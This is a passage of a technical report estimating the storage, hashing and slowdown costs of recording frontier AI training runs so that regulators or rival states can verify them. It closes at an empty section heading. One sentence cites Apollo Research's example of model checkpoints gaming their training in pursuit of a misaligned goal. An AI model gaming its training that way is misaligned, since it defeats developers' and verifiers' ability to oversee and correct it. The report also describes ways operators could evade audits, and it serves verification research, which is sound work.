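# The cost of recording a frontier AI training run so that outsiders can verify it

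## What a verifier needs from the record of a training run

Training is the computation that turns a neural network filled with random numbers into a working AI model. The largest models train for weeks on tens of thousands of specialised chips. An outside observer can learn little from the hardware because, as Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a beneficial run and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Anyone who wants to check afterwards how a company trained its model therefore needs a record made during the run, which the company itself usually writes.

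The operator (called the "Prover" in many papers) is the company or state that trains the model and has to show that it followed some rule. The verifier is the outside party that checks the operator's claims, such as a regulator, an auditor or a rival government. Shavit assumes an operator that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant. This assumption keeps costs down because the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter the operator, rather than watch everything.

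### Training as a chain of steps

A model's weights are the numbers, trillions of them in the largest models, that determine its output. Training adjusts them one step at a time. At each step the chips take a batch of data (for a language model, text cut into word-sized pieces called tokens), measure how badly the current weights predict it, and shift every weight a little to reduce the error. The optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each shift, usually keeps running averages of earlier shifts for every weight. So a step takes in weights *w*, optimizer values *o* and a batch *D*, and gives back new weights and new optimizer values:

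(wₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = T(wₜ, oₜ, Dₜ)

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, described training as a chain of this kind. In principle, anyone who knows the starting weights, the training procedure and the order of the data can recompute the run and arrive at the final model. Shavit notes that in practice hardware noise makes two repetitions of the same steps drift apart, so a verifier who repeats a stretch of training may have to accept a close result instead of an identical one.

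A hypothetical reference run trains a model with 2 trillion weights, 100 billion of them active for any one token, on 50 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps of 100 million tokens each. This requires roughly six operations per active weight per token, or 3×10²⁵ operations in total. On 20,000 chips, the run takes about 43 days, or a little over seven seconds a step, and costs about $42 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour.

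### The training transcript

Shavit defines the training transcript as T = {M, D, W}. M is everything besides the data that someone would need to reproduce the run: the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights), the random seed, and the loss function, which measures error. D is the training data, batch by batch, in the order used. W is a collection of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Most runs can't be resumed from the weights alone, and Shavit adds in a footnote that a checkpoint should also include the optimizer values, which together with the weights make up the full state.

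The checkpoints, W, make verification cheaper. M, D and the starting point already determine the result, but without W a verifier could test the transcript only by repeating the entire $42 million computation. The checkpoints let the verifier start from any saved state, replay the segment up to the next one, and compare the results. They are also the largest part of the record, at terabytes each.

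### What the verifier may want to establish

According to Shavit, a verifier that trusts a transcript can learn from it the total compute, the content of the data (for example, whether it included code for cyberattacks), settings such as the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. A rule can combine these, for instance by capping test scores only for models trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

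A verifier can calculate compute from the size of the model and the number of tokens, but the number of steps is hard to verify. Berghoff observed that an operator could describe a segment as ordinary when it contained many more steps and a large amount of extra data, and that only repeating the segment would settle how many steps it contained.

The operator can easily show that a document was in the training data by producing it and pointing to its place in the record. Showing that some kind of material was left out is harder, because somebody has to search all 50 trillion tokens, or search a sample and accept that a small amount may have been missed.

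An operator can also hide an undeclared training phase by starting from weights that earlier training has already shaped and presenting them as a fresh random start. Shavit describes an operator that reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. He proposes requiring every run to draw its starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them and compare.

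A transcript, however complete, does not show a phase of training that ran on other chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate verifying that the declared uses of AI chips were as claimed from verifying that there were no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. One way to check for undeclared uses is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The operator registers what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Shavit proposes that chips log a fingerprint of their memory at random moments and that inspectors check a random selection of chips. He estimates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000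 chips whose training run used twice the permitted 10²⁵ operations.

The last claim concerns the identity of the final model. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the evaluator has the right model among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's AI. If the transcript ends with a fingerprint of the final weights, the evaluator can check the file under test against it. But operators often compress a model or train it further before release, which changes the fingerprint, so the transcript needs entries for these later stages too. Some claims concern intermediate checkpoints. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for covert misbehaviour, gives the example of a developer claiming that none of them was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. Nobody can test that directly on checkpoints the operator has deleted.

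### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, commonly 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and no one can feasibly find other data with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to a file by publishing its hash. This prevents the operator from later swapping the file for a different one, without requiring it to show the file to anyone.

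Hashing the whole data set in one go would give a single fingerprint, but to check one batch against it the verifier would need all the others as well. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, gets around this. Take eight batches. The operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left, the Merkle root:

```
                    root
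             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The operator publishes only the root. When the verifier later asks to see batch 3, the operator hands over the batch and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. To check the batch without seeing the other seven, the verifier hashes it to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, batch 3 was in the tree in third place, since the path from leaf to root depends on position.

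Each doubling of the number of batches adds one hash to the proof. With the reference run's 500,000 batches, a proof takes 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes. Berghoff's design also puts checkpoints, settings and code in the same tree, and has the operator digitally sign the root so that nobody can replace the tree later.

An operator can commit to its data without disclosing it, which matters to operators because the data and settings are trade secrets. In Shavit's scheme the operator first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it brings the real data and weights into a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the two sides confirm that the files match the hashes and run the agreed checks, and the verifier learns the outcome without seeing the raw data. Hashes can still leak data that a verifier can guess, because anyone who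 suspects that a leaf of the hash tree holds a particular public document can hash the document and compare. Berghoff's statement that the tree's intermediate hashes leak nothing about the data is therefore a little too strong. The standard way to prevent such guessing is to mix a secret random number into each leaf before hashing.

A commitment doesn't guarantee that its contents are true, because an operator can hash an invented list of data as easily as the real one. Berghoff, who was concerned with poisoned training data, points out that even a verified record shows only that the operator trained on the data it named, and that someone still has to examine whether those data were acceptable.

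### Random checks

Random checking works because the operator cannot adapt its story to the verifier's questions after committing to its records. The verifier waits for the commitment, picks records at random, and challenges the operator to open a particular batch or let the verifier replay a particular segment.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them. One check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p. All of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So the chance of finding at least one false record is

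1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks find at least one false record about 96% of the time. In the reference run, 0.1% is 500 steps, or 50 billion tokens, and 3,200 checks cover 0.64% of the steps. A run ten times as long with the same fraction of false records needs the same 3,200 checks for the same chance of finding one, so checking adds proportionally less to the cost of a longer run.

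Rare cheating is harder to detect. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 300 checks if 1% of the records are false, about 3,000 at 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. A verifier who makes 3,200 checks would miss a single false step among 500,000 more than 99% of the time. In a smaller example from Berghoff, the operator has falsified five of 2,500 segments, and a verifier who checks 50 segments misses all five about 90% of the time.

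The formula also holds only if a check always detects a false record. If checks detect false records only half the time, the 96% chance of detection drops to about 80%. *p* is the fraction of records that are false, regardless of how much computation each record covers. An operator that puts its whole hidden phase into one padded segment has falsified only one record, and random sampling will probably miss it.

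### The setting in 2026

One reason for interest in such records is the prospect of an agreement between states that do not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs, with verification as a key part. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. American, Chinese and other researchers have since worked on the problem together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. It describes the available mechanisms as varying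 in maturity. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

The companies have also made promises of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. Anthropic began in October with a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the pledge.

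Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement partly on the grounds that compute and training information is too sensitive to publish. Commitments address the same difficulty. But an evaluator with a staff login sees the files only as they are that day, and has no sure way to tell an original log from one edited later unless the operator committed to the files during the run.

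As of early December 2026, no treaty requires a training transcript of the kind Shavit defines, and no law appears to. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Amodei's November outline for US legislation, which includes audits and embedded evaluators, is still a proposal. The United States and China have a plan for a channel to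 handle AI incidents, which Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI. Neither gives one country a way to check how the other trains its models.

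## How much data a trillion-parameter run produces

The size of a training transcript depends mainly on its checkpoints. The size of each checkpoint depends on how many parameters (weights) the model has and how many bytes the operator saves for each parameter. The sizes below are in terabytes (TB, 10¹² bytes), petabytes (PB, 1,000 TB) and exabytes (EB, 1,000 PB).

### Bytes per parameter

Chips do most training arithmetic in short number formats, which take less memory and time. A common one, BF16, uses 2 bytes per number, so the reference run's 2 trillion weights take 4 TB in this format.

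Those 4 TB are not enough to resume training, partly because BF16 is too coarse to add up small changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. The paper's settings imply that a step at the peak of training typically moves a weight by about 0.000036. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value after each such step. Operators therefore keep a second, "master" copy of the weights in FP32, a 4-byte format. They add each change to the master copy and use a version rounded to BF16 for the arithmetic.

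The optimizer also stores running averages. Adam, for years the standard choice, keeps two for every weight, called moments. One averages the gradient (the direction and steepness of the error at that weight) and the other averages the gradient's square. Together they take 8 bytes per weight in FP32, which brings the full state to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB for the reference run.

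Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* counts 12 bytes per parameter, made up of three 4-byte values. This leaves out the 2-byte BF16 copy, which anyone can recreate by rounding the master copy. An operator that left it out would store 24 TB per checkpoint instead of 28 TB.

Keeping the moments in BF16 reduces Adam's full state to 10 bytes per parameter, but the run itself has to use BF16 moments too. If the operator trains with FP32 moments and rounds them only when saving, a replay starts from a slightly different state and drifts away from the original run.

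Changing the optimizer saves as much. Muon, which DeepSeek used for most of V4-Pro's parameters, keeps one running average per weight instead of two. At each step it updates

M ← 0.95 M + G

where G is the gradient. It then reshapes the result so that the step changes each weight matrix by a similar amount in every direction, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. The reshaping starts afresh every time, so M is all that Muon carries over from one step to the next. DeepSeek kept a version of Adam for a few parts of the model, chiefly the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers, those two tables hold some 1.8 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the total, so they hardly affect the estimate.

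| What the operator saves | Bytes per parameter | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights only | 2 | 4 TB |
| Full state, Adam, FP32 moments | 14 | 28 TB |
| Full state, Adam, BF16 moments | 10 | 20 TB |
| Full state, Muon, FP32 average | 10 | 20 TB |
| Full state, Muon, BF16 average | 8 | 16 TB |

Each checkpoint of the reference run has to include all the model's weights, even though the model uses only 100 billion of its parameters for any one token. Models of this kind, called mixture-of-experts models, contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and picks six per token. With 94.4 million tokens in a batch, the average expert still receives about 1.5 million tokens at every step, so practically all the weights change each time.

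### The reference run's volumes

Saving the full 28 TB after each of the 500,000 steps would produce 14 EB. Saving every 100 steps would produce 5,000 checkpoints totaling 140 PB, and saving every 1,000 steps would produce 500 checkpoints totaling 14 PB. Saving once a day for 43 days would produce about 1.2 PB.

The training data are small by comparison. Programs commonly store a token as a 4-byte number, so 50 trillion tokens take 200 TB, or 400 MB per step. A vocabulary of 128,000 needs 17 bits per token, so tight packing would reduce the total to about 106 TB.

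That figure applies only to text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a run on 45 trillion tokens that include images. An image can't be stored as entries in a fixed vocabulary, so the operator has to keep the picture itself. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels, roughly what one image token might cover, takes about 150 bytes in an ordinary compressed file. If a tenth of the reference run's tokens were image tokens, the pictures would add about 750 TB, bringing the total data close to 1 PB, nearly as large as a set of daily checkpoints.

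Hashes take up very little storage. One 32-byte hash per step adds up to 16 MB over the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a more detailed scheme in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, in which the operator publishes six Merkle roots per layer at every step. For a model with 80 layers, that is about 15 KB per step and 7.7 GB for the run. Even if each of the 20,000 chips hashed its own share of the state at every step, the hashes would total 320 GB, about 1% of one checkpoint.

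### Why nobody can keep the activations

A fuller record would also include activations, the intermediate results that each layer computes for each token. With these, a verifier could check one layer of one step without recomputing the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' six roots per layer commit to six tensors (blocks of numbers) of activations. These are the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values that its attention mechanism uses to relate tokens to one another, and the attention mechanism's output.

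Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that 8,192 numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. Suppose all six tensors have that width and use BF16. Each token then produces

8,192 × 2 bytes × 6 tensors × 80 layers ≈ 7.9 MB

and a step of 100 million tokens produces about 0.8 PB, as much as 28 full-state checkpoints. The whole run would produce about 390 EB.

Real designs vary a good deal around this figure. Many models use narrower keys and values, which lowers it, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wide queries raise it. The model has 128 attention heads of 512 numbers each, so each token's queries contain 65,536 numbers, nine times the model's width. The attention output is the same size before the model compresses it. With 61 layers and batches of 94.4 million tokens, the corresponding tensors would total roughly 1.7 PB a step.

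Operators don't keep all these numbers even for the few seconds of a step. *DeepSeek-V4* describes discarding most of the values that pass between layers and recomputing them when the second half of the step needs them, because memory is scarcer than arithmetic. A verification scheme can do the same. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the operator hashes the six tensors as the run produces them, then discards them. If the verifier challenges a step, the operator recomputes the tensors from the saved weights and data and shows that they match the published roots. This works only if the recomputation gives exactly the same bits.

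### What one stored checkpoint costs

One full-state checkpoint of the reference run fills one 28 TB hard drive. Suppose the drive costs $500. Like the $2 chip-hour, that price is illustrative, and a budget for a real run should use the current one.

Drives fail, so the operator needs some redundancy. A common method splits the data into ten pieces and computes four extra, so that any ten of the fourteen can rebuild the original. This takes 1.4 times the space and raises the cost of drives to $700 per checkpoint. Servers, racks and network equipment might cost about as much again, for a total of about $1,400. The reference run's 20,000 chips cost about $40,000 an hour, so storing a checkpoint costs about as much as two minutes of training.

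Electricity adds little at first. At 10 watts per drive, and the same again for the server and cooling, a checkpoint draws 28 watts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $25 a year. (Over a retention period of many years, power, replacement drives and guards weigh more.)

| Record | Volume | Drives alone | With redundancy and servers | Compared with the $42 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
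| Activations, every step | 390 EB | $7 billion | $20 billion | about 470 times |
| Full state, every step | 14 EB | $250 million | $700 million | about 17 times |
| Full state, every 100 steps | 140 PB | $2.5 million | $7 million | 17% |
| Full state, every 1,000 steps | 14 PB | $250,000 | $700,000 | 1.7% |
| Full state, daily | 1.2 PB | $21,500 | $60,000 | 0.14% |
| Tokenised text | 200 TB | $3,600 | $10,000 | 0.02% |
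| One hash per step | 16 MB | under a cent | under a cent | nothing |

Keeping every state is unaffordable at any plausible price, since the drives alone would cost six times as much as the training. Keeping one state in a thousand is cheap, and would stay affordable even if the assumed price were far too low. It would reach 10% of the cost of the run only if drives cost $3,000 each and server prices rose in proportion. The cost of keeping a state every 100 steps is much more sensitive to the price of drives. At $1,500 a drive, it would rise from 17% to 50% of the cost of the run.

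Using Muon reduces the figures in the full-state rows by 29%. Keeping a second complete copy at another site, which a verifier might well want, doubles them. Both changes matter less than how often the developer saves, which changes the cost by factors of ten.

The operator can also keep a rolling window of recent states, overwriting older ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the storage this would take for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Its BF16 weights take about 810 GB, so a window of 100 steps takes 81 TB. They put the cost below 0.1% of a $100 million budget, and the prices used here put it well below that limit. The same window for the reference run would need 400 TB for weights alone and 2.8 PB for the full state. The weights-only window would let a verifier repeat the model's predictions at a given step, but not the update that followed.

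### How the assumptions compare with real runs

The best public evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights and describe how they trained them. The reference run is similar in size to theirs. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters. Its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion.

Muon seems to have displaced Adam among these models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), by researchers at JPMorganChase, reviews open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training recipes, including GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It lists Muon as the main optimizer for all of them. Kimi K3 uses a variant called Per-Head Muon, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The 10-byte figure is therefore closer to current open practice than the 14-byte one, if these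 companies hold Muon's running average in FP32.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Total ÷ active | BF16 weights | Full state at 10 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 11 | 0.7 TB | 3.6 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 | 2 TB | 10 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 3.2 TB | 16 TB |
| Reference run | 2 trillion | 100 billion | 20 | 4 TB | 20 TB |
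| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 5.6 TB | 28 TB |

Kimi K3's full state under Muon happens to be the same size as the reference run's under Adam, 28 TB. That is a reasonable planning figure for the largest open models of 2026, though somewhat high for a model with 2 trillion parameters.

The reference run's number and size of steps are also realistic. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens in fixed batches of 100.6 million, which takes about 447,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches that started small and grew to 94.4 million, so it took somewhat more than 350,000 steps. The reference run's 50 trillion tokens and 500,000 steps are a little above both models' figures. Its 3×10²⁵ operations are about three times what the same formula gives for V4-Pro.

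Low-precision releases can make the record look smaller than it is. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with most weights in a 4-bit format, about half a byte each, which suggests a file of around 1.4 TB. But SemiAnalysis reports that training adapted to 4-bit weights only from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage after the main run when the model starts learning from example answers. *DeepSeek-V4* also places its 4-bit training after the main run. During the long main run, the operator still has to save a larger state than the release suggests.

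Some details of real runs add to the full state. When training became unstable, as it sometimes did, DeepSeek used an older version of the weights to choose which experts process each token. The system computes these choices some steps in advance and stores them. A checkpoint from such a period must include either the stored choices, at roughly 70 GB for each step computed in advance, or the older weights that produced them. The fix also starts by rolling the run back a short way, so an accurate record includes the steps that the operator computed and then abandoned. These additions don't change the total much, but a replay that omits them will fail.

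Later stages of training can produce additional complete models. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them. *Kimi K3* (Rots, 2026), an independent reimplementation of Moonshot's model, describes nine such specialists. Storing one final full state for each of nine models of that size takes about 250 TB. The reference run covers only the first stage, so a verifier that wants the history of the finished model also needs checkpoints from the specialists.

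Closed laboratories publish few of these figures. Moonshot itself puts Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, so the open reports do not describe the strongest models, which may be larger. A little algebra shows how much that matters. Let N be the total parameters, A the active ones, b the bytes per parameter, B the tokens in a batch and k the number of steps between checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes bN bytes, and the training between two checkpoints takes 6ABk operations. The bytes stored per operation are

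bN ÷ (6ABk)

Storage's share of the training cost doesn't depend on the length of the run, and it depends on the model's size only through N/A, the ratio of total to active parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active, would need 140 TB and about $7,000 for every checkpoint. With the same batch size and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, storage would still come to 1.7% of the cost of training, because storage and training would both cost five times as much.

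The record costs more relative to computation when a model is sparser, meaning that a smaller share of its parameters is active. At the reference prices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's computation would cost about $13.6 million. With Muon and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, its record would cost about $280,000, or 2.1% of that, compared with 1.2% for the reference run with the same optimizer. Nearly all of the difference arises because V4-Pro has 33 total parameters for every active one, while the reference run has 20. For a closed model, a verifier could estimate the relative cost of the record better from this ratio than from the parameter count.

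## Whether writing and hashing the record slows training

Storing a checkpoint is cheap, but if 20,000 chips had to sit idle while it was written to disk, each second would cost about $11 at the reference run's prices. Operators already accept some of this idle time because they save checkpoints to protect the run from hardware failures, whether or not anyone will audit it.

### Checkpoints as protection against failures

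Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips) and had 419 failures in 54 days. Epoch AI converts this to about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the reference run would fail every two and a half hours, or about 410 times in all. The chips work on each step together, so one failure stops all of them, and the run restarts from its last saved state. If the operator saves every half hour, the average failure wastes 15 minutes of work on 20,000 chips, worth $10,000. Over the whole run, that comes to about $4 million, a tenth of the cost of training.

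Saving more often wastes less work but takes more time. Suppose each save holds up training for *c* seconds, each of *g* chips fails at a rate λ, and the operator saves every *t* seconds. In Epoch AI's model, the share of time lost is

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

which is smallest at t = √(2c/gλ). For Llama 3.1, with 2.5 seconds per save, the best interval is about four minutes, and saving and recovery together take 2.1% of the training time. For the reference run, with a stall of 1.5 seconds per save (a measured figure, explained below), the best interval is 2 minutes 44 seconds, or about 22 steps. An operator that followed this rule would write some 22,600 checkpoints. A verifier who wants one every 1,000 steps is asking the operator to keep one in 45.

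Operators normally delete most of these checkpoints, because recovery needs only the latest complete one. Google's software, for example, deletes older checkpoints once every machine has saved the newest, except any it is still copying to cloud storage (Messer and Kakurin, 2025, *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*). Providing occasional checkpoints to a verifier therefore mostly means keeping files that would otherwise be deleted, and adds little writing.

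That could change if operators stop using disks for recovery. Epoch AI points out that chips can hold copies of each other's state in memory. In its Llama example, sending each chip's share of the state to four others takes 0.32 seconds, while saving to storage takes 2.5 seconds. The operator would then need disks only for maintenance and for disasters such as fires and power cuts, so some of the verifier's checkpoints would be extra writes. These would still be a light load, since saving the reference run's 28 TB once an hour averages 7.8 GB/s across the whole cluster.

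### How long the chips wait

Each chip in the reference run holds 1.4 GB of the full state. The usual way to save this state is asynchronous checkpointing. Training pauses while each chip copies its share into the memory of its host (the server it sits in), then resumes while the host writes the data to storage.

The copy has to come from a single moment of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "mutation fence", which prevents the optimizer from changing values until the chips have finished copying them. Without it, a checkpoint could mix values from two steps, and a verifier who replayed the segment would then find a mismatch even though the operator was honest.

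The best public measurement at a realistic model size comes from engineers at PyTorch, the software library that many AI developers use for training. Working with Google, they saved checkpoints of Llama 3 405B from 432 Nvidia H200 chips. An early version of asynchronous saving stalled training for 18.5 seconds per checkpoint. They reduced this to 1.5 seconds by reusing the plan of which chip writes what, moving the background work to a separate process, and reserving host memory that the chips could copy into directly. The full write to cloud storage still took about 135 seconds.

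| Reference run saves every | Average write rate | Added time at 1.5 s per save | Cost of the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (2 hours) | 3.7 GB/s | 0.02% | $8,000 |
| Hour | 7.8 GB/s | 0.04% | $17,000 |
| 100 steps (12 minutes) | 37 GB/s | 0.2% | $83,000 |
| 22 steps (2¾ minutes) | 170 GB/s | 0.9% | $380,000 |
| Step (7.5 seconds) | 3.7 TB/s | 20% | $8.3 million |

The stall might well be shorter for the reference run. At 14 bytes per parameter, each chip in PyTorch's test had to copy about 13 GB, nine times as much as a chip in the reference run. But the reference run's 20,000 chips need more coordination than the test's 432, and having less data to copy does not reduce the time that coordination takes.

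Other results also suggest that occasional saves slow training only a little. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the overhead of its asynchronous saves negligible. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports tests on much smaller machines, where saving the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 blocked training for 8.4 seconds instead of 28.6. Even on those machines, an asynchronous save every 1,000 steps reduced throughput by at most 1.3%. Synchronous saves slow training more because it waits for the entire write. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that switching from synchronous to asynchronous saves, with one save every 30 minutes, shortened the training of its two models by 4% and 9%. Messer and Kakurin report a 6.59% gain in useful training time on a job with 35,000 of Google's own chips, though this includes faster recovery after failures as well as faster saving.

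### How fast storage can take the data

Storage speed limits how often an operator can save, because each background write has to finish before the next begins, or unfinished copies pile up until the hosts run out of memory. If PyTorch's test saved 14 bytes per parameter, the write to cloud storage ran at about 42 GB/s. At that speed, writing the reference run's 28 TB would take 11 minutes, so storage that served 432 chips could only just keep up with a save every 100 steps.

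The largest clusters have much faster storage. Epoch AI puts Meta's storage bandwidth for Llama 3.1 at 2 TB/s, which could write the reference run's full state in 14 seconds. This is more than enough for every schedule in the table except saving at every step, which needs almost twice that bandwidth.

Epoch AI also calculated when storage would start to limit the size of a training run. If Llama 3.1's size and storage stayed fixed, a cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before failures arrived as fast as it could save its state. The same calculation for a 28 TB state gives about 13 million chips, more than 600 times as many as the reference run uses.

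### Saving at every step

Published attempts to save at every step have mostly slowed training a good deal. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving at every step would slow Llama 3 405B by 28%. A slowdown of that size would cost nearly $12 million on the reference run. In the paper's tests of existing methods on a small language model with four machines, training ran 3.5 to 9.5 times slower. *LayerCheck* (2026) reports a slowdown of only 11.7% to 20.0% on three models, including one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. But it reduces the load by not rewriting the full model each time, so a verifier would not have a complete state for every step.

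The record could also be written to drives inside the hosts instead of shared storage. Spread over 2,500 hosts with eight chips each, 3.7 TB/s is 1.5 GB/s per host. When PyTorch's engineers saved to drives inside the hosts, the write took 47 seconds, or roughly 2 GB/s per host or more. Such drives could therefore probably hold a rolling window of every recent state, though with little speed to spare. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* warns that constant writing also wears the drives out.

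Checkmate avoids copying the state from the training chips. Those chips already exchange gradients over the network at every step, and the next state can be computed from the gradients and the previous state. Bhardwaj and colleagues have the network switches send a second copy of the gradients to a group of ordinary processors, the "shadow cluster", which applies the same updates to its own copy of the model. On a testbed with 12 training machines and four shadow machines, this had almost no effect on training speed. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that the shadow cluster would need 166,000 machine-hours on cheap machines without GPUs.

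A shadow cluster could also hash every state without interrupting training, but its processors would have to round every number exactly as the training chips do, or the hashes would differ. The way the design divides the work also assumes that each parameter's update is independent of the others, which is true for Adam but not for Muon. Muon transforms whole matrices at once, so a run that used it would need a different division of the work and more computation.

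### Hashing a checkpoint

Once a host has a copy of the state in its memory, its processor can hash it while the chips go on training. Each of the 2,500 hosts has about 11.2 GB to hash. The speed depends on the hash function. SHA-256 and SHA-3 are American government standards, and BLAKE3 is a newer design built for speed. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives the number of processor cycles each takes per byte on one core of an Intel laptop chip: 1.72 for BLAKE3, 2.05 for SHA-256 and 6.46 for the 256-bit version of SHA-3. Assuming 3 billion cycles a second, this gives the following times:

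| Hash function | Speed of one core | One host's share, one core | One host's share, eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 1.7 GB/s | 6.4 s | 0.8 s |
| SHA-256 | 1.5 GB/s | 7.7 s | 1.0 s |
| SHA3-256 | 0.5 GB/s | 24 s | 3.0 s |

Even the slowest of the three hash functions is fast enough for an hourly checkpoint, and eight cores per host could hash every step with any of them. Hashing the training data adds almost no work, since one core can hash a step's 400 MB of tokens with SHA-256 in about a quarter of a second.

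Some published hashing times are much longer. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that SHA-256 can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. At that speed, a 28 TB file would take most of a day or longer. This is largely because one processor hashes the whole model as a single stream. With a Merkle tree, the hosts can hash their shares at the same time and then combine the results.

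The hash tree needs a layout that doesn't depend on the number of chips. If each leaf covers whatever one chip holds, moving the run to a different number of chips after a failure changes the leaves, and the same training state gets a different root hash. The operator can avoid this by cutting each weight matrix into blocks of a fixed size and ordering the blocks by their position in the model.

GPUs can hash the state while it is still in their memory. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes software that divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them in parallel. The largest model tested was 8.6 GB, and a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. With SHA-3, a GPU was 269 times faster. If SHA-3 was also the function that took 26 seconds, the GPU hashed about 90 GB/s. At that speed, a chip in the reference run would need 16 milliseconds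 to hash its 1.4 GB. Pausing training to do this at every step would add 0.2% to the run, or about $90,000. Spoczynski and Melara say their own GPU design takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is more than ten times faster, but the slower figure is adequate for a budget.

Dedicated hardware is less developed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing network traffic with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. The FPGAs would have to keep up with links of 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 GB/s. At that speed, hashing one host's share of a checkpoint would take 0.9 seconds. This speed is a design target, because the team has not yet built the device.

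### Storing only what changed

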